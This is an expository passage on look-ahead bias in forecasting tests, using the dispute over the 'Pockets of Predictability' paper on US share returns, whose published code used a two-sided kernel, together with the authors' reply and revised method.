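The best local estimate for describing a past date uses observations from both before and after it, but a forecaster has only the earlier ones. The two calculations differ by little more than the shape of the weights, so a forecasting test can easily use the wrong one. Computing the local factors only once, or choosing the bandwidth on the full sample, also lets future data into the forecasts.

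A dispute about share returns shows how much such a mistake can matter. In 2023 Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argued that US share returns are predictable mainly during limited periods, which they called pockets. They first forecast the next day's return with a local regression on a predictor such as the dividend-price ratio. They then used a second local regression to track how much smaller the squared errors of these forecasts were than those of the historical mean. They classified a day as part of a pocket when this second regression predicted an advantage for their forecast.

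Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) replicated *Pockets of Predictability* in a paper with the same title and found that the original paper's published code did not match its stated method. The code used a two-sided kernel, which gives weight to later observations as well as earlier ones. They concluded that correcting this invalidated most of the findings, and that pockets, if they exist, offer little help in forecasting returns.

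Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, accepted that the code mistakenly used a two-sided kernel, but argued that this affected only the classification of days into pockets and that the return forecasts used only past data. They traced the mistake to an old function compiled under a name that suggested it was one-sided. In their view, the error bears on whether investors could have identified pockets in real time, but pockets may still have existed.

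However, a leak in the classification step alone can create false evidence of predictability. Suppose the forecasts' daily advantage over the historical mean is pure noise with an average of zero. A researcher classifies a day as predictable if the average advantage over the 100 days around it, including the day itself, is positive. In 10,000 days, about 5,000 would qualify. The average advantage on those days would be about 0.08 standard deviations, giving a conventional t-statistic of about 5.6, even though every forecast used only past data.

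Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that with the corrected code the evidence becomes notably weaker and often disappears. Many more pockets appear, some lasting a single day, and the forecasts within them are more volatile. They therefore shrink the return forecasts towards zero, keeping about a third of the estimated response. They also limit extreme forecasts, simplify the classification regression and ignore pockets shorter than 21 trading days. They report that with these changes their main conclusions hold again, including that forecasts are better inside pockets than outside.

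The new method finds between 20 and 54 pockets, depending on the predictor. Testing for chance findings reduces the number from 54 to 11 for the dividend-price ratio and from 20 to 7 for the gap between long and short interest rates. For the Treasury bill rate, returns seem more predictable outside the pockets than inside them when the relationship is estimated on the full sample.

Farmer and colleagues introduced shrinkage after seeing the corrected method do badly on the same data, so its success on those data is weaker evidence than success on returns from later years would be. Shrinkage is still a reasonable response to noisy forecasts of share returns, and they report similar results with other amounts of shrinkage.
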